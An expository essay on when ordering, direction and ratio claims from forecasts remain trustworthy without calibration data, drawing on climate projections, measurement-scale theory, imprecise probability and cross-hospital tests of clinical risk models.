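# Forecasting Without Calibration Data: When Order, Direction and Relative Change Can Be Trusted

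## Why a new regime leaves forecasts uncalibrated

Forecasters usually improve by checking their past forecasts against what happened and correcting the next ones. But some forecasts concern conditions that nobody has yet observed, such as the climate of 2050 or the harm that people could do with future AI systems, so there is no record of past success and failure to learn from. In these cases, forecasters often make comparative forecasts instead. For example, they may decline to say how much a region will warm, yet feel sure that it will warm more than its neighbour.

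In an ordinary case, suppose a forecaster in a coastal town announces an 80% chance of rain on a hundred mornings, and rain falls on sixty of those days. Environment Canada's *Probability Calibration*, a short public note on seasonal forecasts, recommends announcing 60% in such cases from then on. The announced 80% is a level forecast, meaning a forecast of an absolute amount or probability. Calibration is the agreement, on average, between forecast values or probabilities and what happens. For rain, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) defines it exactly as p(x = 1 | f) = f, meaning that rain (x = 1) falls on a fraction f of the days with an announced probability f.

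Finding and correcting a miscalibrated forecast requires calibration data, which are pairs of past forecasts and outcomes from the conditions in question. Weather services have many such pairs. Bickel and colleagues collected almost 13 million from three American providers, covering 734 weather stations over two years. With that many pairs, even modest errors are easy to see. The National Weather Service's three-day-ahead forecasts for the warm season gave an average 16% chance of rain, but it rained 22% of the time. A user who knows this can adjust the next forecast.

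Now the coastal forecaster moves inland, to a drier place. Suppose that the forecaster relies on a single sign, a bank of cloud at dawn, and that in both places the cloud appears before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. On the coast it rains on 30% of days, so the chance of rain after a cloudy dawn is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

Inland, where it rains on 10% of days, the same calculation gives a 31% chance of rain. A forecast of 63%, which is correct on the coast, is about twice as high as it should be inland, even though the forecaster reads the clouds just as well there.

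A regime is a set of conditions under which the relation between forecasts and outcomes stays the same. The coast and the inland town are different regimes. Calibration is a property of a forecaster in a particular regime, because a forecasting rule can be internally consistent and still fail to match the frequencies of the world it is applied to. *One Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026) draws this point from several decades of statistical theory. The forecaster who has just moved has a thick notebook, but it covers only the coast, so it contains no calibration data for the inland town. A few seasons there would supply some.

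### Weather has an archive and climate has none

Climate forecasters cannot calibrate their forecasts by waiting a few seasons. *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, 2007) sets out the consequences for complex climate models, the large computer simulations of atmosphere and ocean behind most regional projections.

A weather model produces forecasts every day, and the observations needed to check them arrive within days. Forecasters use the resulting archive to find systematic errors and to translate the model's state into the likely state of the real atmosphere. Weather forecasting is close to interpolation because tomorrow will probably resemble days already in the archive.

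Climate forecasting lacks such an archive for two reasons. First, the outcomes of interest lie decades ahead, and modellers replace a model long before those outcomes can be observed. Second, greenhouse gases are pushing the climate into a state that nobody has experienced, so every projection is an extrapolation. Waiting longer would solve the first problem but not the second. On this argument, even if a system were known to give reliable probabilities for the twentieth century, it would have no demonstrated reliability for the twenty-first. Modellers have no pairs of forecasts and outcomes from the new state, so they can neither calibrate their models for it nor confirm that their way of forecasting works there.

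Stainforth and colleagues give only a little weight to testing models against the past. Modellers already knew the past record, including what scientists have inferred about ancient climates, when they built and adjusted the models, so a good match is partly a product of the fitting. A match is also evidence only about the old conditions. These tests are useful for exposing flaws when a model fails to reproduce the past, but success gives only a limited kind of confidence. The paper gives the example of a person who has always lived in Spain and then visits South Africa. The traveller may well expect different speed limits but will assume that cars drive on the right, when in South Africa they drive on the left.

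Agreement among models doesn't make up for missing calibration data either. Modelling centres use the same textbooks, read one another's results and face the same limits on computing power, so their models can share the same errors. The fraction of simulations that give a result is also not its probability, because that fraction depends on the modeller's choices. For example, sampling evenly over the speed at which ice falls through clouds gives a different spread of results than sampling evenly over the time it stays there, though both quantities describe the same physics.

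Stainforth and colleagues do not extend all this to global mean temperature, where much simpler energy-balance calculations support the complex models. Later evidence supports that exception. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with observations up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. Many of the projections had assumed the wrong forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other drivers. When the researchers compared warming per unit of forcing instead, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

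This good record is evidence against any claim that forecasts for a new regime are worthless. But it covers only one very well-understood quantity, and virtually all of the models were obsolete by the time their forecasts could be checked. Some of the successes were also lucky. Several models from the 1970s ignored the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made their climates respond too strongly, and left out every driver except carbon dioxide, which made the total warming influence too weak. The two errors offset each other, so the temperatures came out about right. There is no reason to expect such errors to keep offsetting each other when conditions change.

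Machine learning has sharpened the contrast between weather and climate forecasting. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now rival physics-based ones at forecasting weather up to about a month ahead, and that they give well-calibrated ranges of outcomes with less computation. For many future climate conditions, however, there are no data to train on, and some of the conditions that planners ask about will never occur. The researchers conclude that learning the climate's response from observations alone appears infeasible. Weather services also apply local corrections to their models, but according to *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013), how to modify these corrections for a changed climate "can only be guessed".

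An unprecedented value does not always mean a new regime. Beucler and colleagues cite studies in which AI weather models did worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes. But *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that AI models that forecast probabilities were well calibrated for extreme heat and missed far fewer records than the leading physics-based system. These models probably stayed calibrated because a heat record can arise from an unusually strong combination of familiar weather conditions, in which case the old relation between forecast and outcome still holds. The study does not establish whether they would fail further outside their training data.

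### No outcomes, a few outcomes, or outcomes from somewhere else

A forecaster's difficulty depends on what evidence is available in the new regime. In the worst case there are no outcomes to check forecasts against, and much of AI risk assessment is close to this. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that the chance of a harmful scenario would ideally be estimated from incident records or tests in near-real conditions, but that the records are lacking and the tests are intractable. Forecasters then have only their knowledge of how the system works. Climate modellers use physical law this way, and reject a model that fails to conserve energy whatever else it gets right.

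Sometimes a few outcomes from the new regime are already available. The current generation of climate models had observations only up to 2014 for its historical simulations, and the years since then account for nearly a third of all warming to date. In *ClimateBench v2.0*, Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) propose reserving those years as a test. To estimate how much could be learned from those years, they treated one climate model's output as the truth and fitted a much simpler model to its temperature record. With data up to 2014, a climate that is very sensitive to greenhouse gases but strongly cooled by air pollution fitted about as well as a less sensitive climate with weaker cooling, and the possible warming by 2050 ranged over almost a full degree. Adding data from 2015 to 2025 roughly halved the variance of that estimate.

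The 2007 statement that climate models have no new outcomes to be tested against therefore needs a modest amendment, at least for global temperature. Nearly all of the gain came from one number, the amount of warming since 2014, and Watson-Parris and colleagues warn that a single number can be enough to reject a model but not to reliably rank the models that pass. They treat agreement with the decade's observations as necessary but not sufficient for trust. Having few outcomes makes calibration harder even in a stable regime. Environment Canada considers 30 years of past seasonal forecasts too few for perfect calibration at every location.

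The remaining possibility is to borrow outcomes from a related regime. In *Toward seamless prediction*, Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008) suggested correcting climate projections with the errors that similar models make in seasonal forecasts, whose outcomes are known within months. The idea has some physical basis, because clouds and convection matter on both time scales.

Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016), in *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability*, tested whether errors in past seasonal forecasts can be used to correct climate projections. They ran one atmospheric model on a coarse grid and on a fine one, and used the fine version's climate for 2075–2099 as a substitute for the real future. They then measured how far off the coarse version's seasonal forecasts for 1979–2003 had been, and used the result to correct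 its late-century probabilities of unusually wet and dry seasons. The corrected probabilities were closer to the fine version's results in all 21 land regions, and the error for dry Mediterranean summers fell by 34%.

That uniform success overstates how well the correction worked. For each region, the researchers chose the fraction of the correction that gave the smallest error against the late-century truth, and because they could choose zero, the error could not rise. The sizes of the chosen fractions are better evidence. For June to August, the best fraction was more than half in most regions, and for dry Mediterranean summers it was the full correction, so the seasonal errors did carry information about the late-century ones. But the coarse and fine versions were closely related and used the same prescribed sea temperatures, so the experiment could not detect an error common to both.

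### What people hope to save

Forecasters who can't predict levels may still be able to make comparative claims, which relate two quantities, or one quantity at two times, without giving either level. An ordering claim says that one quantity will exceed another, for example that land will warm more than ocean. A direction claim says that a quantity will rise or fall, for example that Mediterranean winters will become drier. A relative-size claim gives a ratio or a percentage change. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a prediction that damages will be ten times what they would have been without large language models. This prediction could be shown wrong, since a tenfold increase ought to appear in yearly estimates of real harm.

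The inland forecaster example shows why people expect comparisons to last. When the forecaster moved inland, the chance of rain fell from 63% to 31% after a cloudy dawn and from about 10% to about 3% after a clear one. Both old figures are badly wrong inland, but a cloudy dawn is still the better sign of rain because the move shifted both chances the same way. Similarly, a thermometer that reads two degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. Whether an error cancels like this depends on its form and on the kind of claim. Even in the rain example, the ratio between the two chances rose from about 6.5 to more than 11.

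Climate modellers already rely on comparisons in this way. To enter the benchmark of Watson-Parris and colleagues, a model must show the land warming more than the ocean, and the Arctic warming at least 1.5 times as much as the globe. The physics behind both patterns is well understood. Land, for example, has less evaporation to cool it. The test is much looser about the amount of warming, accepting any long-run rise between 1 and 7 degrees from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

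Other comparisons are much weaker. Stainforth and colleagues looked at Mediterranean winter rain in 408 versions of one climate model with doubled carbon dioxide. The change ranged from a fall of 28% to a rise of 20%, so even the direction is uncertain on that evidence. Ordering can also be wrong, even in a familiar regime with a huge archive. Bickel and colleagues found that when The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when it gave 80%. By contrast, day-ahead forecasts from another provider, CustomWeather, were considerably too low, but in most cases rain was more likely when the forecast was one percentage point higher. Its forecasts still separated wetter days from drier ones, an ability known as discrimination.

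The traveller from Spain knew that the speed limit, a level, might change, but thought the side of the road was too basic to question. The claim that comparisons are safer than levels therefore has to be tested case by case. That means asking what has to stay the same between the old regime and the new for a given ordering, direction or ratio to hold, and how to check this, both while outcomes are missing and once they start to arrive.

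## Which comparisons survive which errors

Forecasters can test a comparative claim before any outcomes arrive by asking which errors in their forecasts would make it false. Suppose a forecast of x corresponds to a true value of f(x). In a familiar regime, forecasters can find f from calibration data. For The Weather Channel's next-day rain forecasts, for example, f(70) was 84. In a new regime f is unknown, but a forecaster may have reason to believe it belongs to a certain class, such as the functions that add a constant to every forecast. A claim passes the invariance test for that class if it is true for every function in the class.

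### Three forecasts and four errors

Forecasts of 10, 20 and 40 for items A, B and C imply an order, with C above B and B above A. They also imply that the gaps are 10 and 20, that the second gap is larger than the first, and that B is twice A and C is twice B.

Suppose the forecasts for A, B and C are 10, 20 and 40, and every true value is 30 higher, at 40, 50 and 70. The forecasts have the right order and the right gaps of 10 and 20, but they make C twice B when it is actually 1.4 times B. Subtracting one forecast from another cancels a constant error, but dividing one by another does not.

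An error that multiplies every forecast by the same number cancels out when one forecast is divided by another. Suppose forecasts of 10, 20 and 40 cases of an illness include only the cases doctors report, and doctors everywhere report a third of them. The true values are then 30, 60 and 120. Each is still twice the one before, but the gaps between them are three times as large as forecast.

An increasing curve is any function that gives a higher true value for a higher forecast, however unevenly. Suppose the forecasts are 10, 20 and 40. If the curve is the logarithm to base 10, the true values are 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. The order is still correct, but the two gaps are equal, so the claim that the second is larger is wrong. With a curve that flattens faster, the true values might be 50, 67 and 80, making the second gap smaller than the first. Curves like this are common where values level off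 near a limit, as exam marks do when good students approach full marks.

The last error affects only one item. If the forecasts for A and C are right but the forecast for B is 25 too low, the true values are 10, 45 and 40, so B is actually higher than C. In general, such errors can't be described by a single function of the forecast, because two items with the same forecast could have different true values.

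| Error | True values for forecasts of 10, 20 and 40 | Order | Second gap is larger | Size of gaps | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 30 | 40, 50, 70 | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fail |
| Multiply by 3 | 30, 60, 120 | Survives | Survives | Fails | Survive |
| Multiply by 3, then add 30 | 60, 90, 150 | Survives | Survives | Fails | Fail |
| Increasing curve (logarithm) | 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fail |
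| Error in one item (B is 25 too low) | 10, 45, 40 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fail |

An ordering can still be trusted if item-specific errors are known to be small enough. If no forecast is wrong by more than 4, the order of A and B is correct, because their forecasts are 10 apart and the two errors together can close a gap of at most 8. The same limit would not guarantee the order of two items with forecasts of 20 and 25, which are only 5 apart.

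The same rules apply to claims about direction, which compare one quantity at two times instead of two items. A constant error cancels only if it is in both of the numbers compared. Suppose a model's values are always 30 too low, and it gives 10 for this year and 20 for next year. The true values are 40 and 50, so the model correctly predicts a rise. But a forecaster who compares the model's 20 for next year with this year's measured value of 40 will wrongly predict a fall.

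### Scales of measurement

Psychologists encountered the same mathematics when they asked what the numbers on a scale mean. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without agreeing. In response, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classified scales by how all their numbers can be changed without defeating the scale's purpose.

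On a ratio scale, such as length, the only permitted change is to multiply every value by a constant, as in converting feet to inches. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also allows adding a constant, because its zero is a convention. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C is therefore meaningless, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any change that keeps the order. Stevens also listed nominal scales, whose numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sums up the resulting rule that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same when they switch between equally legitimate sets of numbers.

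Each of these changes matches an error in the table. A forecaster who believes the forecasts are correct except for an unknown multiplier can treat them as a ratio scale, but if the unknown error is instead an increasing curve, they form only an ordinal scale. The analogy is limited because the forecaster doesn't know f, and each candidate for f implies different true values. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit uses a known formula and leaves the actual temperature unchanged.

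Stevens's rule also excludes some comparisons that look like plain orderings, such as which group has the higher average. Suppose one group has forecasts of 10, 20 and 40 and another has three forecasts of 22. The first group's average is higher, 23.3 against 22. If the truth is the logarithm of the forecast, the averages become 1.30 and 1.34, so the second group's is now higher, even though every pair of items has kept its order. The medians, 20 and 22, keep their order under any increasing curve. Stevens did not want to ban averages on ordinal scales, because they often lead to useful results in practice, and he noted that they go wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. A forecaster can likewise keep a claim about gaps or averages if the curve is probably close to a straight line over the relevant range.

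Economists run into this problem when they estimate the effect of a policy such as a higher minimum wage. They often assume that, without the policy, wages in the states that adopted it would have changed by the same amount as in other states, which they call the parallel trends assumption. But if wages would have gone from $10 to $20 in one group of states and from $20 to $40 in the other, the changes are equal in logarithms but not in dollars. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the assumption holds for dollars, logarithms and every other increasing scale at once. In essence, the population must consist of some people whose exposure to the policy is as good as random and others whose distribution of wages would have stayed the same over time without it.

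This is a demanding condition, but data can sometimes refute it. When Roth and Sant'Anna applied it to American wages between 2007 and 2015, it implied that a negative share of people would have earned about $5 to $7 an hour, which is impossible. The data from 2010 to 2015 did not clearly contradict the condition, though that does not show that it holds.

Sometimes a stronger comparison survives on a different scale. In the rain example, the ratio between the chances of rain after a cloudy dawn and after a clear one changed when the forecaster moved inland, but the ratio between the odds (the chance of rain divided by the chance of no rain) did not. On the coast, the odds were 1.71 after a cloudy dawn and 0.107 after a clear one. Inland, they were 0.444 and 0.028. The move multiplied both odds by the same number, about 0.26, so the first remained 16 times the second. This happened because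 clouds appeared before the same fractions of rainy and dry days in both towns. If clouds had become a better or worse sign of rain, the factor of 16 would have changed.

### When part of the error is shared

Real forecasts usually contain several errors at once, some common to both items and some not. A formula for this case comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he wanted to place handwriting specimens on a scale of excellence using only judgements about which of two was better. A judge's impression of each specimen varies from one occasion to the next. A judge in a generous mood may rate both specimens a little higher than usual, which barely changes the comparison. But an unusually fine specimen can also make the other look worse, so the two impressions move in opposite directions.

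The forecaster's version needs three numbers. The forecast gap between the two items is d. The spread of the error in each forecast is s, measured as a standard deviation. The correlation between the two errors is r, which is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. Shared error makes r high. The error in the gap is the difference between the two errors, and its variance, the square of its spread, is

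s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r).

If the errors follow a bell curve, and the forecaster began with a flat prior, which treats every possible true gap as equally plausible in either direction, then

chance that the order is right = Φ( d / (s√(2(1 − r))) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a forecast gap of 10 and an error spread of 20, the chance is 0.64 if the errors are unrelated and 0.87 if their correlation is 0.9. The forecasts for the two levels are equally poor in both cases.

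| Error spread s | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 40 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A forecast of the gap between two quantities can be less accurate than a forecast of either one. If the errors in the two forecasts each have a spread of 20 and are unrelated, the error in the gap has a spread of 28. That spread falls below 20 only if the correlation between the errors is above 0.5. At lower correlations, the predicted order may still be useful because it depends only on the sign of the gap, not its size.

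A shared cause also has to affect both items about equally. If one forecast has an error spread of 20 and the other 40, the gap between them still has an error spread of 20 even with a perfect correlation, and the chance that a forecast gap of 10 has the right sign is only 0.69. The 0.87 in the earlier example also depends on the flat prior. It would fall to 0.80 if the forecaster already believed that the items were similar, with a true gap centred on zero and a spread of 10.

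Without calibration data, a forecaster has to assume s and r. Even Thurstone, who could ask a judge to compare the same pair many times, had to assume something about r. If every pair of specimens has its own correlation, there are more unknowns than equations however many specimens there are. With one correlation for all pairs, the problem becomes solvable at five specimens, which give ten equations for nine unknowns. Many later users of his model drop the correlation. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), which concerns judgements of qualities such as loudness, gives a version that combines the two spreads as though the errors were unrelated. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) keeps the correlations and balances fit to the data against simplicity. Both models can be fitted to recorded comparisons, but a forecaster in a new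 regime has no outcomes to fit.

Estimating r by running several models and checking whether their forecasts for the two items rise and fall together can make a forecaster too confident in the order. If all the models make the same mistake about one of the items, this check will not reveal it.

### Comparing under many probabilities at once

A forecaster who can't justify a single value for s and for r can consider a range of both. Every entry in the table above is greater than 0.5, so if the flat prior and the bell curve are acceptable, the forecaster can say "this item probably exceeds that one" without choosing among the nine combinations. The probability that the statement is correct ranges from 0.57 to 0.99, depending on the combination.

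This way of reasoning goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes, who argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that many probabilities have no numerical value. He also held that some pairs of probabilities can't be ranked, and that in others one is clearly greater but nobody can measure the difference. In the chapter *Other Methods of Determining Probabilities*, he identified two kinds of pair that he thought people could always compare. The first is a conclusion and the same conclusion with something added, since two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. The second is a conclusion before and after a single independent piece of relevant evidence arrives.

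Later theorists of imprecise probability replace the single probability distribution with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions but disagree with one another. Ding, Holliday and Icard (2021), in *Logics of Imprecise Comparative Probability*, study a rule under which one event counts as more likely than another only if it is more likely under every distribution in the set.

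For example, let A be the chance that a river floods a town in the next decade, and B the chance that it floods the town and also destroys the bridge. Suppose engineers know that half of such floods would destroy the bridge, but can only put the chance of a flood somewhere between 10% and 60%. Then B lies between 5% and 30%. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish on their own that A is larger. But B is always half of A, so A exceeds B under every distribution in the set.

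The engineers don't need to know that the fraction is exactly half. If it could be anything from 20% to 90%, they can no longer say that A is twice B, but A still exceeds B, because a flood that destroys the bridge is also a flood. This is the first of Keynes's two kinds of pair. If B instead concerned a bridge on another river, with the same range of 5% to 30% and no known link to the first, then A might be 10% and B 30%, and the forecaster would have no grounds for ordering them. The ordering therefore depends on the link between the two quantities, and a forecaster who publishes only the two ranges leaves that link out.

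Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares two bets whose ranges of average payoff overlap almost completely. The bets are on a coin whose chance of landing heads, p, is somewhere between 28% and 70%. The first bet pays 4 for heads and nothing for tails, so its average payoff is between 1.12 and 2.80. The second pays 4.1 for heads and loses 0.3 for tails, so its average payoff is between 0.93 and 2.78. Neither bet beats the other when the whole ranges are compared, a test Troffaes calls interval dominance. But comparing the bets at each value of p shows that the first is always better, by 0.3 − 0.4p, which falls to 0.02 when p is 70%.

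Comparisons like these can also carry over when someone learns something new. Ding and colleagues describe a patient whose doctor tells her about a gland and a disease that she had never heard of. The doctor says that if the gland is swollen, she is more likely than not to have the disease. An examination then finds that it is swollen. She now has good reason to think that she probably has the disease, though she can't tell from what she has learned whether the chance is 51% or 99%. Her conclusion is only as reliable as the doctor's statement, which presumably rests on other patients' outcomes.

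If every distribution must agree on a comparison, many pairs stay unordered. Keynes's example is a walker who sees a high barometer and black clouds, and has no rational basis for calling rain either more or less likely than not. Frank Ramsey (1922) mocked this position by comparing Keynes to a surveyor who gives a mountain hidden in mist a "non-numerical height" because he can't see whether it is taller than the others. A forecaster can accept Ramsey's point that the mountain has a height and still use a set of distributions to describe what is unknown about it. A surveyor who knows that one point lies on the slope below another can say which is higher without seeing either.

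### Whether the comparison is untested too

One objection is that trusting an ordering requires assumptions about the new regime that no outcomes from that regime support. The forecaster must assume that one increasing function applies to both items, that their errors are strongly correlated, or that some fixed relation links the two quantities. Stainforth and colleagues argued that forecasters cannot confirm a climate model's reliability in a state that nobody has observed. If that is right, it is hard to see how they could confirm the reliability of its rankings there.

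The objection is correct, but an ordering requires weaker assumptions than exact levels do. Exact level forecasts are right only if f leaves every forecast unchanged. The ordering they imply is right whenever f is increasing, such as when it leaves forecasts unchanged, adds a constant or multiplies by a positive number. By Keynes's rule about conjunctions, the ordering is at least as probable as the exact levels from which the forecaster derived it.

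Most useful level forecasts are approximate, and approximately correct levels can still give the wrong order. Suppose the forecasts for two items are 20 and 21, and the true values are 21 and 20. Both forecasts are within 5% of the true value, but the order is wrong. For items this close together, the order is harder to get right than the approximate levels. The order becomes the safer claim when the gap between the forecasts is large compared with the errors that the items do not share.

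A weaker assumption can still be false. Even in a familiar regime, f was not an increasing function for The Weather Channel's forecasts of 70% and 80%. Forecasters therefore need some reason to believe the assumption in each case, and these reasons differ in strength. The ordering of the flood and the destroyed bridge follows from logic, so no change of regime can overturn it. The claim that land warms more than ocean rests on well-understood physics. The claim that two errors are highly correlated because they were correlated in the past is much less secure, since a change of regime could affect one item and not the other.

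A sceptic can ask for a justification of each reason in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar regress for sets of probabilities. If a single number is too precise, a set with exact boundaries may be too, which suggests using a set of sets, and so on. The article recommends adding only as much complexity as the problem requires. For example, we can ignore the Moon when calculating the path of a cannonball, but not when calculating the tides. In comparative forecasts, forecasters usually cannot ignore item-specific errors, because a large enough one can reverse any ordering that logic does not guarantee.

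## When rankings of cases and systems carry over

Existing studies give some evidence of how large item-specific errors tend to be. Researchers in medicine and machine learning often take a forecasting system to a new place, wait for the outcomes, and compare how much accuracy its ranking and its numbers have lost. In many of these tests the ranking lost much less than the numbers did, but there are clear exceptions.

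### How to score a ranking

Suppose a hospital forecasts the risk of death for five patients, and we somehow know their true risks.

| Patient | Forecast | True risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | Survived |
| B | 60% | 10% | Survived |
| C | 70% | 20% | Survived |
| D | 80% | 40% | Died |
| E | 90% | 60% | Died |

Every forecast is too high. Together they imply 3.5 deaths, but only two patients died. The forecasts still rank the patients correctly by risk, and both patients who died had higher forecasts than the three who survived.

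The usual measure of discrimination, or how well forecasts separate cases with the event from cases without it, is the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. In the example, pairing each patient who died (D and E) with each who survived (A, B and C) gives six pairs. The patient who died had the higher forecast in all six, so the AUC is 1. If B and E had died instead, E's forecast would have been higher than those of A, C and D, but B's would have been higher than only A's. The AUC would then be four out of six, or 0.67. Forecasts with no information give an AUC of about 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

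The curve in the name plots sensitivity against one minus specificity as a threshold moves across the range of forecasts. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the event whose forecasts are above the threshold, and specificity is the share of cases without the event whose forecasts are at or below it.

The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it stays the same when they are all transformed by the same increasing function. Halving all five forecasts, for example, would leave it at 1. Because the AUC is an average over many pairs, it gives little assurance that any particular pair is in the right order. With an AUC of 0.9, about one pair in ten is in the wrong order.

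### Two tests between hospitals

*Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses a patient's medical history and monitor readings from the operation to forecast whether the patient will die in hospital after surgery. The researchers trained one version on records from a hospital in Seoul and another on records from one in Chengdu, then tested each version in both places. The databases held 173,990 operations in all, and the patients differed considerably. About 10% of those in Seoul were in the two classes for severe illness, compared with 35% in Chengdu, yet the death rate was higher in Seoul (0.58% compared with 0.38%).

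| Trained in | Tested in | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Seoul | 0.937 | 0.35 |
| Seoul | Chengdu | 0.878 | 0.28 |
| Chengdu | Chengdu | 0.907 | 0.40 |
| Chengdu | Seoul | 0.908 | 0.49 |

The Chengdu version ranked patients as well in Seoul as in Chengdu. The Seoul version ranked them somewhat less well in Chengdu than in Seoul, but when a Chengdu patient who died was paired with one who survived, the patient who died still had the higher forecast in 88% of pairs. The test sets contained only 128 deaths in Seoul and 53 in Chengdu, so small differences between the AUCs could be due to chance.

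The calibration slope is b in the line that best fits the outcomes:

log-odds of death = a + b × log-odds of the forecast,

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. For perfectly calibrated forecasts, a is 0 and b is 1. A slope between 0 and 1 means that higher forecasts went with higher risks, but that the forecasts were too far apart. For the Seoul version in Chengdu, b was 0.28 and a was −4.63. On that line, patients with forecasts of 10% and 90% had actual risks of about 0.5% and 1.8%. The order is right, but the larger risk is 3.4 times the smaller instead of nine times, and the gap is about one percentage point instead of 80. A fitted line shows only the overall trend, so even a positive slope does not rule out a stretch where higher forecasts went with lower risks.

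The move between hospitals does not seem to explain these low slopes, because both versions also had low slopes at their home hospitals, and the Chengdu version's slope was closer to 1 in Seoul. Huang and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare deaths during training, which probably explains much of the overestimation. Their study is therefore good evidence that a model can rank patients usefully while giving them useless probabilities, but weaker evidence of how much a change of regime harms calibration.

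When an event is rare, even a model with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms, which leaves doctors with a difficult decision. At the model's home site in Chengdu, a threshold low enough to catch 81% of the deaths also flagged 127 survivors per 1,000 operations, and only 2.2% of the flagged patients died.

A smaller study of thyroid cancer found much the same pattern. After surgery, many patients receive radioactive iodine, which the remaining cancer cells absorb, but some cancers do not respond to it or stop responding. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 302 patients at a hospital in Nanjing to build and test a model that forecasts this resistance before treatment begins. They then applied it to 122 patients at a hospital in Zhenjiang. The AUC was 0.896 in Nanjing and 0.892 in Zhenjiang.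 The slope was again low in both places, at 0.366 and 0.304.

The average forecast did change, from too low in Nanjing to too high in Zhenjiang. The model gave an average risk of 7% in Nanjing, where 16% of the patients developed resistance, and 24% in Zhenjiang, where 15% did. Correcting the model with the Nanjing outcomes would have roughly doubled its forecasts, raising the Zhenjiang average to about 51%. Calibration data from the wrong regime would therefore have made the forecasts much worse without changing the ranking.

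Tan and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of patients contributed to the change. A mutation the model relied on heavily was present in 24% of the Zhenjiang patients but 2% of those in the Nanjing test set. Follow-up was also shorter in Zhenjiang, so the researchers may have missed some later cases.

Only 18 patients in Zhenjiang developed resistance, and the 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.83 to 0.96. An overall AUC near 0.9 also doesn't rule out groups in which the ranking failed. Among the 12 patients without a common mutation in the BRAF gene, the AUC was 0.344, which is worse than guessing, though 12 patients are too few to establish that the ranking was reversed.

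### Causes, effects and the mix of cases

Whether a move damages the ranking or the probabilities depends partly on what causes what, as van Amsterdam showed in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2025). Case mix means the kinds of patient a clinic sees. A specialist hospital, for example, sees more high-risk patients than a family doctor does. Van Amsterdam defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same.

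Suppose a model forecasts heart attacks over the next ten years from two of their causes, age and cholesterol. A specialist hospital may have more old patients, but a patient of a given age and cholesterol level has the same risk there as elsewhere. Forecasts that were exactly right for each kind of patient therefore stay calibrated. But discrimination usually changes, because it depends on how varied the patients are.

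Now suppose a model uses chest pain and a heart trace to judge whether a patient is having a heart attack, so this time it predicts a cause from its effects. A cardiac centre sees more heart attacks, but they produce the same symptoms there as elsewhere. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the condition, and specificity only on those who don't, so neither changes when the condition becomes more common. The AUC also stays the same, but the predicted probabilities become wrong.

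The forecaster who moved inland with a single sign of rain was in the same position as the second doctor. Clouds at dawn appeared before the same fraction of rainy days in both towns, and before the same fraction of dry days. The calculation requires only that, even though the clouds do not result from the later rain. The AUC of the cloud forecast is 0.80 in both towns, although the chance of rain after a cloudy dawn is half as high inland.

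Some predictors are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Yellow fingers can help predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If smoking becomes more or less common, neither calibration nor discrimination is guaranteed to carry over.

The AUC can fall even when forecasts still rank cases correctly by risk. For example, half of a family doctor's patients might have a 5% risk of illness and half a 45% risk, while a specialist's patients are split evenly between 25% and 45%. If both doctors' forecasts match these risks exactly, both rank their patients correctly, but the AUC is 0.77 for the family doctor and 0.61 for the specialist. The specialist's AUC is lower because the patients' risks are more alike, so chance plays a larger part in which of them fall ill. Before concluding that a ranking has failed, a forecaster should check whether the cases have become harder to tell apart.

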